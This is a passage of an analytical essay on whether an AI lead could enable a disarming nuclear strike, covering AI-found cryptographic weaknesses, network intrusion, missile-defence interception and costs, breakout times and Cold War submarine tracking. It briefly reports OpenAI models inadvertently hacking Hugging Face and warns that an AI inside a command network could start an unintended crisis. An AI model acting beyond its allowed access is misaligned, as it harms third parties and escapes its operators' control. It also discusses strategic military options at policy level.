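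The best recent evidence on whether a discovery stays exclusive comes from cryptography, the mathematics used to keep messages secret and prove who sent them. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

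Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. A state with an AI lead that found such a weakness therefore could not safely assume that nobody else had.

The evidence has limits. The statement doesn't say whether the companies found the same weaknesses, and it withholds their methods and the exact timing. Both companies are American, and pimpale suspects that the leading laboratories are so evenly matched largely because researchers carry secrets from one to another. A Chinese laboratory might have taken months longer. But the companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs", and they have now told everyone else that the weaknesses exist.

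They said the weaknesses are mathematical, pose no immediate threat to the public, and do not affect the US post-quantum standards. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He expected exploiting it to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Nobody has named the affected algorithms. The NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, but it had not approved any of them for national security systems, and it did not say in its guidance that they are broken.

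Neither the companies' statement nor these reports mention nuclear command networks. The episode is evidence about how long a discovery stays exclusive, but it does not show that any nuclear network is weak. Breaking a cipher can let an enemy read or forge messages, but it does not by itself stop a genuine order from arriving.

Target dates for the planned repairs range from mid-2027 to 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027. They were among eight technology companies that backed the NSA's call, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. Britain aims to move its highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Matishak and Martin give American deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important federal systems and 2035 for the rest, while Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move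 to quantum-resistant encryption*, gives 2030 for the whole transition. Under any of these government timetables, old cryptography could stay in use for years after both sides know of a weakness.

The discoveries also illustrate a choice that the leading state would face. A government that keeps a weakness secret can use it against a rival, but leaves its own networks exposed if they rely on the same mathematics. American officials chose to warn people, but they would have less reason to disclose a flaw in software that only the rival used.

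### Access the leader cannot rely on

To use a flaw when it chooses, the leader would probably need to enter the network beforehand and stay there. If the laggard has a 5 per cent chance of discovering the intrusion each month, the leader's chance of staying hidden for a year is 54 per cent. If it has to stay hidden in five separate networks, the chance is about 5 per cent. The laggard might also discover the intrusion and leave the access open to watch the leader or feed it false readings.

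Since the leader can practise only on a copy of the network, it would also have to keep its AI inside that copy. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner. An AI that got into a real command network could start a crisis that its government did not intend.

Even a deliberate intrusion could provoke the launch it was meant to prevent, because the laggard may be unable to tell spying from the start of a disarming strike. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States threatened to consider using nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked its command network. Acton (2018), in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, called this threat the wrong solution to a real problem. The laggard might also blame the leader for somebody else's intrusion, because identifying the intruder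 could take time. The Institute for Defense Analyses advises planners to assume that they cannot identify an attacker at once, and to prepare for crises in which the attacker stays anonymous.

Fearon thinks that mutual hacking could make war slightly less likely. If each side suspects that the other has penetrated its systems, neither can be confident that a complex operation will work. That would change if one state's AI could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its rival's networks. Fearon expects this to make conventional attacks much more effective, at least for a while, but does not know whether it is realistic or whether the rival would notice in advance. A rival with near-frontier AI would have a better chance of noticing, since it could continually use that AI to search its networks for intruders.

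## Could missile defence make up for an imperfect strike?

If a strike misses a submarine, the leader can still try to shoot down the missiles it fires. In the Substack essay, Pimpale considers missile defence the part that makes a disarming strike viable, because only it can make up for mistakes in all the other parts. At a minimum, it should be able to stop the warheads from one missed submarine, which means 12 from a Chinese submarine or about 64 from a Russian one.

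### Three chances to stop a missile

A long-range missile's flight has three phases, and the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) explains why interception is hard in each.

During the boost phase, a missile's engines burn for three to five minutes. The exhaust is easy to see, and a single hit can stop every warhead and decoy on board. But sensors need about 30 seconds to detect a solid-fuel missile and another 15 to work out its course, which leaves an interceptor roughly two minutes to reach it. The interceptor must therefore start from nearby, often over or next to the laggard's territory. A late hit may also leave the warhead intact, and it would then fall somewhere else along the route.

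In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space. This lasts 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the United States, so the leader may have time for more than one attempt to intercept it, and an interceptor can travel a long way to reach it. But the laggard can use decoys. There is no air in space to slow a light object, so a foil balloon follows the same path as a warhead. The laggard can release many balloons and put the warhead inside one of them. To the sensors on the kill vehicle, the part of the interceptor that steers into the target, they all look like points of light until a few seconds before impact. The laggard can also blind the leader's radars. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres across, which would block some of the main tracking radars.

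In the terminal phase the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, which slows the decoy balloons and exposes them. By then less than a minute remains before impact, so each battery of interceptors can protect only a small area. The US Army's THAAD system has a range of up to 200 kilometres and was built to stop slower missiles, so defending the whole country would take many batteries.

### American interceptors and Golden Dome

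Only one deployed system defends the American mainland against ICBMs. Its 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California are designed to hit warheads in midcourse. They destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024. The conditions were favourable, as only two tests used targets with the range of an ICBM, and in every successful test the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. The Pentagon's testing office says the system can stop a small number of missiles that carry simple countermeasures. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, do not expect planned improvements to make it much more capable in the next 15 years. If China were the leader, it would start with even less, since it has no known nationwide defence.

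Golden Dome is President Trump's plan for a much larger system, with interceptors on land, at sea and in space. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in space account for about 70 per cent of the purchase cost, and the total would fall to $448 billion without them, according to Defense One. The Pentagon's estimate is $185 billion, which is widely viewed as far too low, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). The CBO and Pentagon estimates may describe different systems, because the Pentagon has published few details. Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the CBO had to assume the number and type of space interceptors in the plan.

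Trump wants Golden Dome working by 2028, according to The Washington Times (2026). Congress provided about $25 billion in 2025, and the Pentagon has asked for another $17 billion, according to Senator Merkley's office. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, warned in August 2026 that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made funding it a priority (Novelly, 2026, *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). He has also said that the Pentagon will not produce space interceptors if it cannot do so affordably. The programme's first goals are now narrower than Trump's order, and are to stop an attack on American leaders or one by a smaller power such as North Korea.

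The CBO's version includes three ground sites with 60 interceptors each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. The table gives estimates of how many warheads would get past those 180 interceptors, or today's 44, if a strike missed one submarine. The estimates assume the leader spreads its interceptors evenly over everything that might be a warhead, and each interceptor succeeds or fails independently.

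| Interceptors and success rate | Chinese boat, no decoys | Chinese boat, nine decoys per warhead | Russian boat, no decoys | Russian boat, nine decoys per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 at 55% | 0.7 | 10 | 40 | 62 |
| 180 at 55% | almost none | 4 | 7 | 54 |
| 180 at 90% | almost none | 0.7 | 0.2 | 48 |

Today's system would have nearly an even chance of stopping everything fired by one Chinese submarine that used no decoys. More and better interceptors would help a lot, and AI could plausibly improve them, since much of a kill vehicle's performance depends on software. But convincing decoys would undo most of the improvement, especially against a Russian submarine. The table also leaves out faults that all the interceptors share, such as a design flaw, which firing more of them would not overcome.

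### Why most space interceptors would be out of reach

Attacking missiles in the boost phase avoids the decoys, and interceptors in orbit can reach missiles that interceptors on ships or on the ground cannot. But a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, so at any moment nearly all of the interceptors are too far from a given submarine to reach its missiles.

Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate how many the leader would need. Their method amounts to

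*N* = *n* × 4 sin *L* × (*R*/*r*)²

where *n* is the number of missiles fired together, *L* the highest latitude that the satellites cover, *R* the Earth's radius and *r* the distance an interceptor can fly before it is too late. If a missile burns for 190 seconds, and an interceptor leaves 30 seconds after launch at four kilometres a second, *r* is 640 kilometres. With satellites covering latitudes up to 42 degrees, only about one in 270 is close enough. Because *r* is squared, halving it means buying four times as many.

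The table compares published estimates. The last column shows each estimate multiplied by 12, for a Chinese submarine that fires all 12 of its missiles at nearly the same time.

| Source | Missile | Interceptors per missile | For 12 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lair and colleagues | Chinese silo missile, 190-second burn | 250 | 3,000 |
| American Physical Society | North Korean Hwasong-15, 289-second burn | 400 | 4,800 |
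| CBO | ICBMs in general | 780 | 9,400 |
| Lair and colleagues | Imagined fast missile, 100-second burn | 1,400 | 17,000 |
| American Physical Society | North Korean Hwasong-18, 170-second burn | 1,600 | 19,000 |

The estimates differ partly because Lair and colleagues assume that an interceptor reaches full speed instantly, while the American Physical Society allows time for it to accelerate. The society also requires at least one interceptor to be within reach at every moment.

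The figure of 1,600 interceptors for one North Korean missile applies to the solid-fuel Hwasong-18, and only if the interceptors fire automatically 45 seconds after launch. Allowing people 30 seconds to decide raises it to 3,600. The same study also gives 1,600 as the number needed for four of the slower-burning Hwasong-15s, so the figure means little unless the missile is named. Both 1,600 figures assume that interceptors never fail, and even then Alaska and some northern American cities would be undefended.

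The last column overstates the problem if the submarine fires slowly. New satellites come into range about every 200 seconds. A submarine that launched one missile a minute, the rate Pimpale assumes, would have about four in the air during each period, and the leader would need a third as many interceptors. But the leader could not count on a slow launch, because a Soviet submarine launched 16 missiles in under four minutes in 1991.

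The leader would also have to replace about a fifth of these interceptors every year, because the thin air at the low altitudes they need drags satellites down within about five years.

### Pimpale's argument about costs

The usual objection to missile defence is that missiles are cheaper than the means to stop them. Strategists measure this with the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. In an example Pimpale published in June 2026, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the leader has to spend $10 for every dollar the laggard spends.

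In a Substack essay, Pimpale argues that an AI lead could reverse this. Much of an interceptor's price covers design, software, paperwork and management, which AI could take over. If the leader's interceptors fell to $100,000 while the laggard's missiles stayed at $1 million, the leader would spend ten cents to counter each dollar the laggard spent on missiles. Pimpale estimates that 100,000 space interceptors might then cost about $20 billion, half of it for launch, and that the price of a ground-based interceptor could fall from $70 million to about $3 million. Pimpale thinks a leader with hundreds of these ground-based interceptors, each carrying many kill vehicles, could stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each.

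The example assumes that the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold cut. A tenfold cut would bring the price to $1 million, the same as the missile's, even if the laggard got nothing from AI.

### When the laggard has AI too

A laggard with near-frontier AI would also save money. If the price of its missiles also fell to $100,000, each missile would cost the same as one interceptor, but the leader would need several interceptors per missile. The American Physical Society says that American crews would fire four or five at each object that might be a warhead. If a missile carried one warhead and nine convincing decoys, the leader would need at least 40. If the interceptors were based in space, the leader would also have to pay for all the satellites that were too far away to reach the missile.

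One consideration works strongly in the leader's favour. It has to stop only the missiles that survive its first strike. If one in ten survives, the laggard must build ten missiles to add one to its salvo. The ratio is therefore

*k* × *s* × (price of an interceptor ÷ price of a missile)

where *k* is the number of interceptors the leader must buy for each missile in the salvo, and *s* is the share of the laggard's missiles that survive. With both prices at $100,000 and *s* at one in ten, the leader spends 40 cents per dollar if *k* is 4, but $4 if *k* is 40 and $160 if it is 1,600.

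To break even, the leader's engineering has to stay cheaper than the laggard's. Interceptors start at ten times the price of missiles in the example, so the leader has to have cut its costs by

10 × *k* × *s*

times as much as the laggard has. When one missile in ten survives, this is simply *k*. To turn it into an AI lead, assume that AI cuts both sides' costs at the same steady rate, with the laggard some years behind. The table uses a fast rate, at which costs fall tenfold every two years, and a slower one, at which this takes five.

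| Defence | Times cheaper the leader must be | AI lead, costs fall tenfold in 2 years | AI lead, costs fall tenfold in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-based, no decoys | 4 | 1.2 years | 3 years |
| Ground-based, nine decoys per warhead | 40 | 3.2 years | 8 years |
| Space-based, lowest estimate | 250 | 4.8 years | 12 years |
| Space-based, against a missile like the Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 6.4 years | 16 years |

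A six-month lead would make the leader's engineering 1.8 times cheaper at the fast rate and 1.3 times cheaper at the slow one, which is not enough for any row in the table. If every missile survived, the required leads would be two years longer at the fast rate and five years longer at the slow one. Even the hundredfold advantage in Pimpale's example, where the laggard saves nothing, would be enough for only the two ground-based defences.

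The leader would have to keep this advantage for the three to five years Pimpale allows for building the shield, and then for as long as it relied on the shield, since the laggard could add missiles at any time. That may be impossible, because costs can't keep falling tenfold forever. Metal, fuel and factories set a minimum, and once the leader's costs approach it, the laggard's costs start to catch up.

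The figures leave out some costs on both sides. The laggard must pay for trucks or submarines as well as missiles, and the leader must pay for radars. A leader with a much larger economy can also afford to outspend its rival. The United States could perhaps spend $4 for every Russian dollar, but it could not do the same against China, and no country could keep up at $160. The American Physical Society estimates that, without any savings from AI, each extra North Korean missile would force the United States to spend about 1,000 times the missile's cost on space interceptors. The society accepts that cheap commercial rockets and satellites might cut this ratio by a factor of ten or more, but that would still leave it near 100 to one.

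### Would AI make hardware ten times cheaper?

Pimpale's main evidence for large savings comes from the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development make up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent pays for building and launching the rockets.

If AI did all the research and administration for free, the companies would pay only for building and launching, and their costs would fall by a factor of two to three. To cut costs tenfold, they would also have to reduce the cost of building and launching by 68 to 80 per cent. Some of that cost is engineers' time, but it also includes welding, assembly, launch crews and materials.

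Pimpale replies that the price of parts also includes a lot of engineering. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. This is a fair point, and a country building 100,000 satellites would not pay today's price. But Pimpale attributes the high price to development, testing and small production runs. Mass production spreads those costs even without AI, and parts still need physical tests.

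Interceptor prices are also far above $100,000. The lowest estimate that Lair and colleagues found for a space interceptor dates from the early 1990s and equals $1.3 million in today's money. They think it unlikely that anyone could build one so cheaply. The US Navy's newest missile-defence interceptor costs nearly $30 million, and the price has been rising.

The interceptors' weight also makes them expensive to launch. Lair and colleagues estimate that a four-kilometre-a-second interceptor and the satellite that carries it would together weigh 715 kilograms. At the current commercial price of a Falcon 9 rocket, launching one would cost about $3 million. Launching 100,000 would cost about $300 billion and take some 4,100 flights, followed by about 800 a year for replacements. Pimpale assumes instead that the much larger Starship rocket will bring launch costs down to about $100 a kilogram.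 That could happen with or without AI, but it depends on SpaceX reusing its rockets.

AI would barely reduce some costs. Each American ground-based interceptor sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for labour and materials. By Pimpale's figures, the cost of an interceptor and its silo would therefore fall from $91 million to $24 million, less than a fourfold drop. He suggests grouping several interceptors to share the cost. Testing is also slow and expensive. An intercept test of the current system costs $200 million to $300 million, and a leading state would want many tests before relying on a new interceptor to protect its cities. Pimpale calls mass production the central technical uncertainty, because much manufacturing know-how isn't written down for an AI to learn.

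The evidence supports AI cutting costs two- to fourfold better than it supports a tenfold cut, and mass production would reduce them further. Interceptor costs might still fall more than missile costs, because interceptors need more new design work. The laggard's cheapest countermeasures, such as foil balloons, would save the least, but only because they already cost so little.

### Decoys, faster missiles and attacks on satellites

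Frederick Lamb chaired the American Physical Society's study, and Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, co-chaired it. The two also wrote the 2026 assessment. Their work treats countermeasures as the main obstacle to missile defence. According to the study, American intelligence agencies concluded in 1999 that countries building their first long-range missiles would probably have countermeasures by the time they tested the missiles. They could use simple balloons, jammers or fragments of their own rockets. By then, Russia and China had been working on countermeasures for decades.

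As with decoy trucks, better AI cannot help if the sensors record no difference between real and fake targets, and a telescope records almost no difference between identical balloons at the same temperature. Pimpale proposes using a laser to reveal which objects are heavy. A pulse that boils a little material off the surface would push a light balloon off course but barely move a heavy warhead. The idea is promising, but no country has such a weapon ready. The laggard could respond with heavier decoys, but its missiles could then carry fewer warheads.

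Space interceptors face different countermeasures. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a missile only 5 per cent heavier could finish burning in 100 seconds. By the formula above, cutting the burn from 190 seconds to 100 would force the leader to buy about five times as many satellites. The laggard could also fire cheap rockets with no warheads, which would use up as many interceptors as real missiles do. It would have to build either kind of rocket before the strike.

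The laggard could also shoot the satellites down. According to Lair and colleagues, a 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that small ground-launched weapons could destroy unprotected interceptors at about a fortieth of the interceptors' cost. Pimpale points out that the laggard would have few such weapons left after a successful first strike. It would therefore have a better chance earlier, while the leader was still assembling the shield, though an attack then could start a war.

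### Weapons that avoid the shield

A defence against ballistic missiles doesn't stop weapons that arrive another way. The American Physical Society lists underwater drones, cruise missiles and short-range missiles fired from ships near the coast. Cruise missiles fly low, so ground radars detect them late. Glide vehicles launch on a rocket, then steer through the upper atmosphere, where midcourse interceptors can't follow them. Interceptors in space could still hit the rocket during its boost phase.

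Pimpale doubts that many of these weapons would matter after a first strike. Cruise missiles mostly need aircraft or submarines to carry them close to their targets, and the strike would have destroyed most of these carriers. Ordinary air defences can also shoot down the slower missiles. He considers Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, the least credible threat, because nobody outside Russia has confirmed that it works and it can reach only coastal targets. He would defend these targets with active sonar and ordinary torpedoes.

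That judgement is reasonable for today's arsenals, but a laggard that saw its rival building missile defences would change its arsenal to get around them. Pimpale mentions that Russia could leave Poseidon nuclear torpedoes waiting on the seabed, where a strike on submarines would miss them. A laggard could also smuggle a few bombs into the leader's cities, as Fearon suggested, despite the risks. Neither method needs advanced AI or a large budget. To be confident that nothing would get through, the leader would have to search its own ports and coasts as thoroughly as it searched the laggard's territory.

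## Would the rival have time to respond before the weapons were ready?

A leading state whose AI can design a disarming system still has to build it, and the lagging state can use that time to adapt. In his and Lalwani's interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy compared how fast AI progress turns into a usable advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the advantage arrives first, the lagging state is vulnerable until it adapts. A sudden jump in AI could cause this, but so could the lagging state's slow bureaucracy, even if AI improved steadily.

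Let *B* be the breakout time, meaning the time from gaining a sufficient AI lead to having a usable disarming capability in the field. Let *W* be the time before the laggard notices, and *R* the time its response takes. The window lasts

*W* + *R* − *B*,

and if the result is negative, the laggard has adapted before the weapons are ready.

### How long the leader would need

Every weapons programme includes some work that AI can speed up a great deal, such as design and software, and some that it can't, such as sea trials and shipbuilding. Pimpale points out that even an infinitely capable AI would stop speeding up research once people could not run experiments any faster, a case of what engineers call Amdahl's law. If a programme would take *T* years without AI, and AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times faster, it now takes

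*T* × (*f*/*k* + 1 − *f*).

Suppose AI makes 70 per cent of a ten-year programme ten times faster. Seven years of work shrink to 0.7, the other three are unchanged, and the programme takes 3.7 years. A rival six months behind would have the AI that the leader started with for the last 3.2 years of the programme.

| Share of a ten-year programme that AI speeds up | Time at tenfold speed | Time at 50-fold speed | Time if AI did its share instantly |
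|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5.1 years | 5 years |
| 70% | 3.7 years | 3.1 years | 3 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1.2 years | 1 year |
| 99% | 1.1 years | 0.3 years | 0.1 years |

If AI made work ten times faster, a ten-year weapons programme would still take at least a year, so a state with a six-month lead could not finish before its rival had the same AI. It could finish in time if AI made work 50 times faster, but only if that speedup applied to at least about 97 per cent of the programme.

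The formula assumes that the slow work follows the fast work. A leader could overlap them, for example by digging interceptor silos while AI was still writing the software, but in the 70 per cent case this would save at most 0.7 years.

Much of the work could be slow. At one flight a day, the 4,100 Falcon 9 launches for Pimpale's space interceptors would take more than 11 years. If the larger Starship lifted 100 tonnes each time, about 715 flights would be enough, but daily launches would still take about two years. Armed forces would also have to test the equipment, train crews and rewrite their plans. Winter-Levy expects these institutional delays to outlast the technical ones, because a mistake could provoke the nuclear attack that the leading state wants to prevent.

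### If robots build the weapons, or the lead widens

Robots could speed up the work that better designs don't. If they cut the three slow years in the example to one, the whole programme would take 1.7 years. The laggard would then have 1.2 years with the leader's original AI instead of 3.2.

But a state would first have to build the robots, and AI expertise may not be the main limit on how fast it could do so. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon suggests that AI's most important military effect may be to make one country's arms industry far more efficient than anyone else's. He thinks this would depend more on a country's government and society than on its AI. Pimpale considers China's industrial capacity stronger than America's. The United States could therefore lead in AI and have better designs but still manufacture more slowly than China.

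A widening lead gives the leader only limited help. In the earlier example of a laggard with a tenth of the leader's chips, a six-month lead grew to two years and eight months. When the 3.7-year programme finished, the laggard's best AI would match what the leader had one year into the programme. But the laggard would already have had AI as good as the leader's original AI for 3.2 years, and most ways of hiding missiles don't need anything newer. The leader's improving AI would also do little to shorten the programme, which would take at least three years however large *k* became.

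A wider lead matters more if the leader uses it to find new methods partway through the programme. The laggard might spend three years countering one kind of sensor and then face another it had not foreseen.

### Estimates of breakout time

Pimpale estimates a breakout time of two to five years, starting when the leader has a sufficient AI lead. The estimate is for a scenario set between 2032 and 2038, after AI has progressed at about its recent pace. In this scenario, AI does nearly all routine office work and most programming but is not necessarily superintelligent, and both the United States and China have built it into their arms industries. Some of this may happen sooner, given how much code AI already writes. The estimate also assumes that the leader can defeat the laggard's countermeasures faster than the laggard can invent them.

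Two years looks too short by Pimpale's own figures, because the missile shield alone would take three to five years to build. The leader could break out in two years only if it started construction before it had a sufficient lead, or attacked without the shield.

Pimpale also doesn't say how large a lead would be enough. The essay puts the current American lead at seven months, and a rival seven months behind would match the AI the leader started with long before even the shortest breakout time was over. Mueller, another contributor to the collection, likewise assumes that militaries will need more than a few years to absorb AI that outperforms people across a broad range of tasks.

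The case for a faster threat is that science could advance much faster than shipbuilding. In the undersea-sensing example from Pruet and colleagues, a tenfold speed-up begins in 2030, so by 2040 the science would have reached the level normally expected in 2130. The US Navy plans twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first deployed, the science of detecting it would be 50 years beyond what planners had expected for the end of its service life.

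*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) describes the same problem as two clocks, one for science and one for defence programmes. Planners have relied on science and defence programmes advancing in step. Construction of the first Columbia submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take about ten years. The two papers share an author, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

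Slow defence programmes hold back the leader as well as the laggard, because the leader still has to manufacture a detector that works in a laboratory in 2035 and install it at sea. But sensors may take much less time to build than submarines. If the leader can field a new seabed sensor in four years and the laggard needs 11 to build a new submarine, the laggard can't rely on better submarines. It would have to do something quicker, such as change its patrol areas or put more missiles on trucks. *R* is therefore the time the laggard needs for its fastest adequate response, which may not involve the system under threat.

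### What the laggard can see

The rival can respond early only if it has some warning. Winter-Levy contrasts physical construction, which other states can watch, with better analysis of data that the leader already collects. Satellites can photograph new interceptor silos, radars can track thousands of new objects in orbit, and ships laying sensors across an ocean are easy to spot. Pimpale thinks a large missile defence would be very difficult to build in secret.

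An intelligence agency that installs a better model on its existing computers gives no such warning. Within a week, the agency might be able to find missile trucks in ten years of stored satellite pictures, and nothing outside the building would change. Pruet and colleagues consider it an open question whether AI will make major discoveries inside a data centre with almost no outward sign. In the past, research on that scale needed so many people and so much money that rivals had some idea of what was happening.

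Generous and colleagues think AI will be especially useful on problems where answers are easy to check. They estimate that in a few minutes, for a few hundred dollars, AI could invent and test a thousand methods of factoring large numbers, which would help to break codes. They include finding new ways to identify underwater vehicles among these easily checked problems. That seems optimistic for missile submarines. To check a detection method, the leader needs recordings from times when it knows a submarine was nearby, and it has few of those for the quietest boats.

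Some preparations would be visible, but the laggard would not know what they were for. Pimpale suggests that a leader could disguise nuclear weapons in orbit as a data centre, in breach of the Outer Space Treaty, or secretly give the Starlink communications satellites the ability to track objects by radar.

The table applies the formula for the window to three imagined cases.

| Case | Leader needs (*B*) | Laggard notices after (*W*) | Response takes (*R*) | Window |
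|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader builds interceptors; laggard adds warheads and decoys | 3.7 years | 6 months | 2 years | None, with 1.2 years to spare |
| The same, but the laggard's leaders argue for two years first | 3.7 years | 6 months | 4 years | About 10 months |
| Leader analyses old pictures better; a spy reports it and the laggard sends its trucks out of their garages | 6 months | 2 years | 1 week | 1.5 years |

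The laggard's safety depends mostly on how quickly it acts if the leader's preparations are visible, but almost entirely on how quickly it discovers them if they are hidden. Spies help, but governments can misread what they learn. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, China could watch American laboratories closely and still be surprised.

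A leader that prepared entirely in secret would have to attack with the weapons it already had, without a new missile defence. Its strike would therefore have to be close to perfect. Better analysis of existing data might locate nearly all of the rival's missile trucks, but it would probably not find every submarine, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist.

Pimpale sees two advantages in preparing openly. A laggard that realized it had no chance might give in without a war, and a leak would not ruin the plan. But the laggard can start on countermeasures from the first day.

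### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

A hidden advantage of this kind opened a window of opportunity during the Cold War. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green (2015) describe large American efforts to track Soviet missile submarines and mobile missiles, and conclude that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts admit.

The US Navy tested its first long-range seabed listening array in the Bahamas in 1951, and had arrays along both American coasts by 1958. The network, called SOSUS, picked up the steady tones of a submarine's machinery and propeller, and in good conditions it could detect a noisy boat across an ocean basin. It gave only a rough position, and merchant ships and whales caused many false alarms, so an aircraft or a submarine had to find the boat. From the early 1960s, new American attack submarines were much quieter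 than Soviet ones and had a large advantage in any pursuit. Geography also helped the US because Soviet boats had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, to reach the open Atlantic.

*Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015), a blog post, lists three conditions that the American advantage depended on. Soviet submarines had to stay relatively noisy and keep patrolling in open seas, and their commanders had to remain unaware of how often Americans followed them.

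None of these conditions lasted. In the late 1960s John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began giving the Soviet Union secrets about American submarine operations and SOSUS. Soviet shipyards later built quieter boats. Longer-range missiles let those boats threaten American cities from defended waters near home instead of crossing the Atlantic. But these changes took more than a decade.

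According to Winter-Levy, the window never allowed a disarming strike. Pimpale writes that by the 1980s the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines, but a single missed boat could carry 16 missiles. A disarming strike would have required the Navy to follow every boat at sea and sink them all at about the same moment, while other forces destroyed nearly 1,400 silos before their missiles could be launched. The blog post describes a more modest strategy, in which the United States would still have had missiles at sea, and the Soviet Union would not, after both sides had launched their land-based missiles.

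The record is also less certain than a short summary suggests. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises Long and Green's research but expects critics to object to how often the two write "likely" or "could have" about American capabilities. Long and Green also warn readers not to confuse their claims with stronger ones.

Even a partial capability was useful to the United States. Its Maritime Strategy of the 1980s explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a war (Ford and Rosenberg 2005, *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*).

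The most worrying part of this history for a modern laggard is how slowly a superpower responded to a threat to its most important weapons. Suppose a laggard took six months to notice a threat and ten years to respond. If the leader's programme took 3.7 years, the window would last 6.8 years. If AI shortened the response as much as it shortened the leader's programme, the window would last only six months.

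But the American advantage also took a long time to build, and the Soviet Union needed a spy to learn how exposed its submarines were. A rival with near-frontier AI could find out much sooner by listening to its own submarines and using its AI to try to detect them. Stefanick expects protection for missile submarines to improve faster than the threats to them, partly because the same technologies can be used to protect submarines and to threaten them.

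### What the laggard could do

The table gives rough judgements of the laggard's main options.

| Response | Speed | Cost | Risk of accident or war | If the AI lead is already large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send trucks and submarines out | Days | Wear on vehicles and crews | Moderate | Fails if the leader can follow moving launchers |
| Launch on warning | Weeks with good sensors, years without | Satellites and radars | High | Fails if the strike lands first or blinds the sensors |
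| Build more warheads and launchers | Years | High | Moderate | Helps at first, then less as the leader's production speeds up |
| Copy or steal AI | Days to months | Low | Low unless discovered | Still useful, but the laggard needs enough chips |
| Sabotage the leader's AI | Months | Low to moderate | Low for hacking, very high for missile strikes | Fails once the leader has built its weapons |
| Negotiate a treaty | Years | Concessions | Lowers the risk | Possible, but on bad terms |

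Dispersal is the quickest response, and it needs no advanced AI. If China kept a third of its 132 mobile ICBM launchers on the road in peacetime, an attacker would have to find 44 moving trucks instead of striking known garages. Winter-Levy warns that many such measures, including radio silence and delegated launch authority, make accidents more likely. For example, crews who drive faster to avoid satellites crash more often.

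Launch on warning is the most dangerous option, because early-warning systems have produced several false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that it raised the chance of a mistaken launch from 0.1 per cent a year to 1 per cent. Over 20 years, the total chance would rise from 2 per cent to 18 per cent. That increase would be worth accepting only if the laggard thought an attack was quite likely.

Building more weapons is an effective short-term response. If each weapon's chance of surviving is independent of the others', doubling the arsenal squares the leader's chance of destroying all of it. A 60 per cent chance falls to 36 per cent, and to 13 per cent if the arsenal doubles again. Pimpale says the Soviet Union responded this way to American work on missile defence, and that even a country without much AI could do the same. Past arms races ended when both sides found them too expensive,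 but AI might keep cutting the leader's costs faster than the laggard's. Pimpale therefore doubts that a build-up would protect a laggard in the long run, though one only six months behind would soon get the same savings.

The laggard could also prepare other kinds of weapons. Generous and colleagues recommend that the United States keep many ways of retaliating ready, including designs it developed but chose not to deploy, because one breakthrough would be unlikely to defeat them all. They admit that this could start a destabilising arms race. Pimpale considers a more desperate option, bombs that the laggard would explode on its own soil to spread radioactive fallout as far as the leader's territory. No missile defence could stop them, but most of the fallout would land near the explosions, so the threat would be greatest to the laggard's own people.

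A rival can shrink the lead through copying and theft, and research methods are probably easier to steal than a finished model. Companies protect their methods much less carefully than governments protect military secrets, while a trained model can be several terabytes, which is hard to copy without setting off alarms. Delaney points out that even with the same models as the United States, China might still fall behind because it has fewer chips to run them on.

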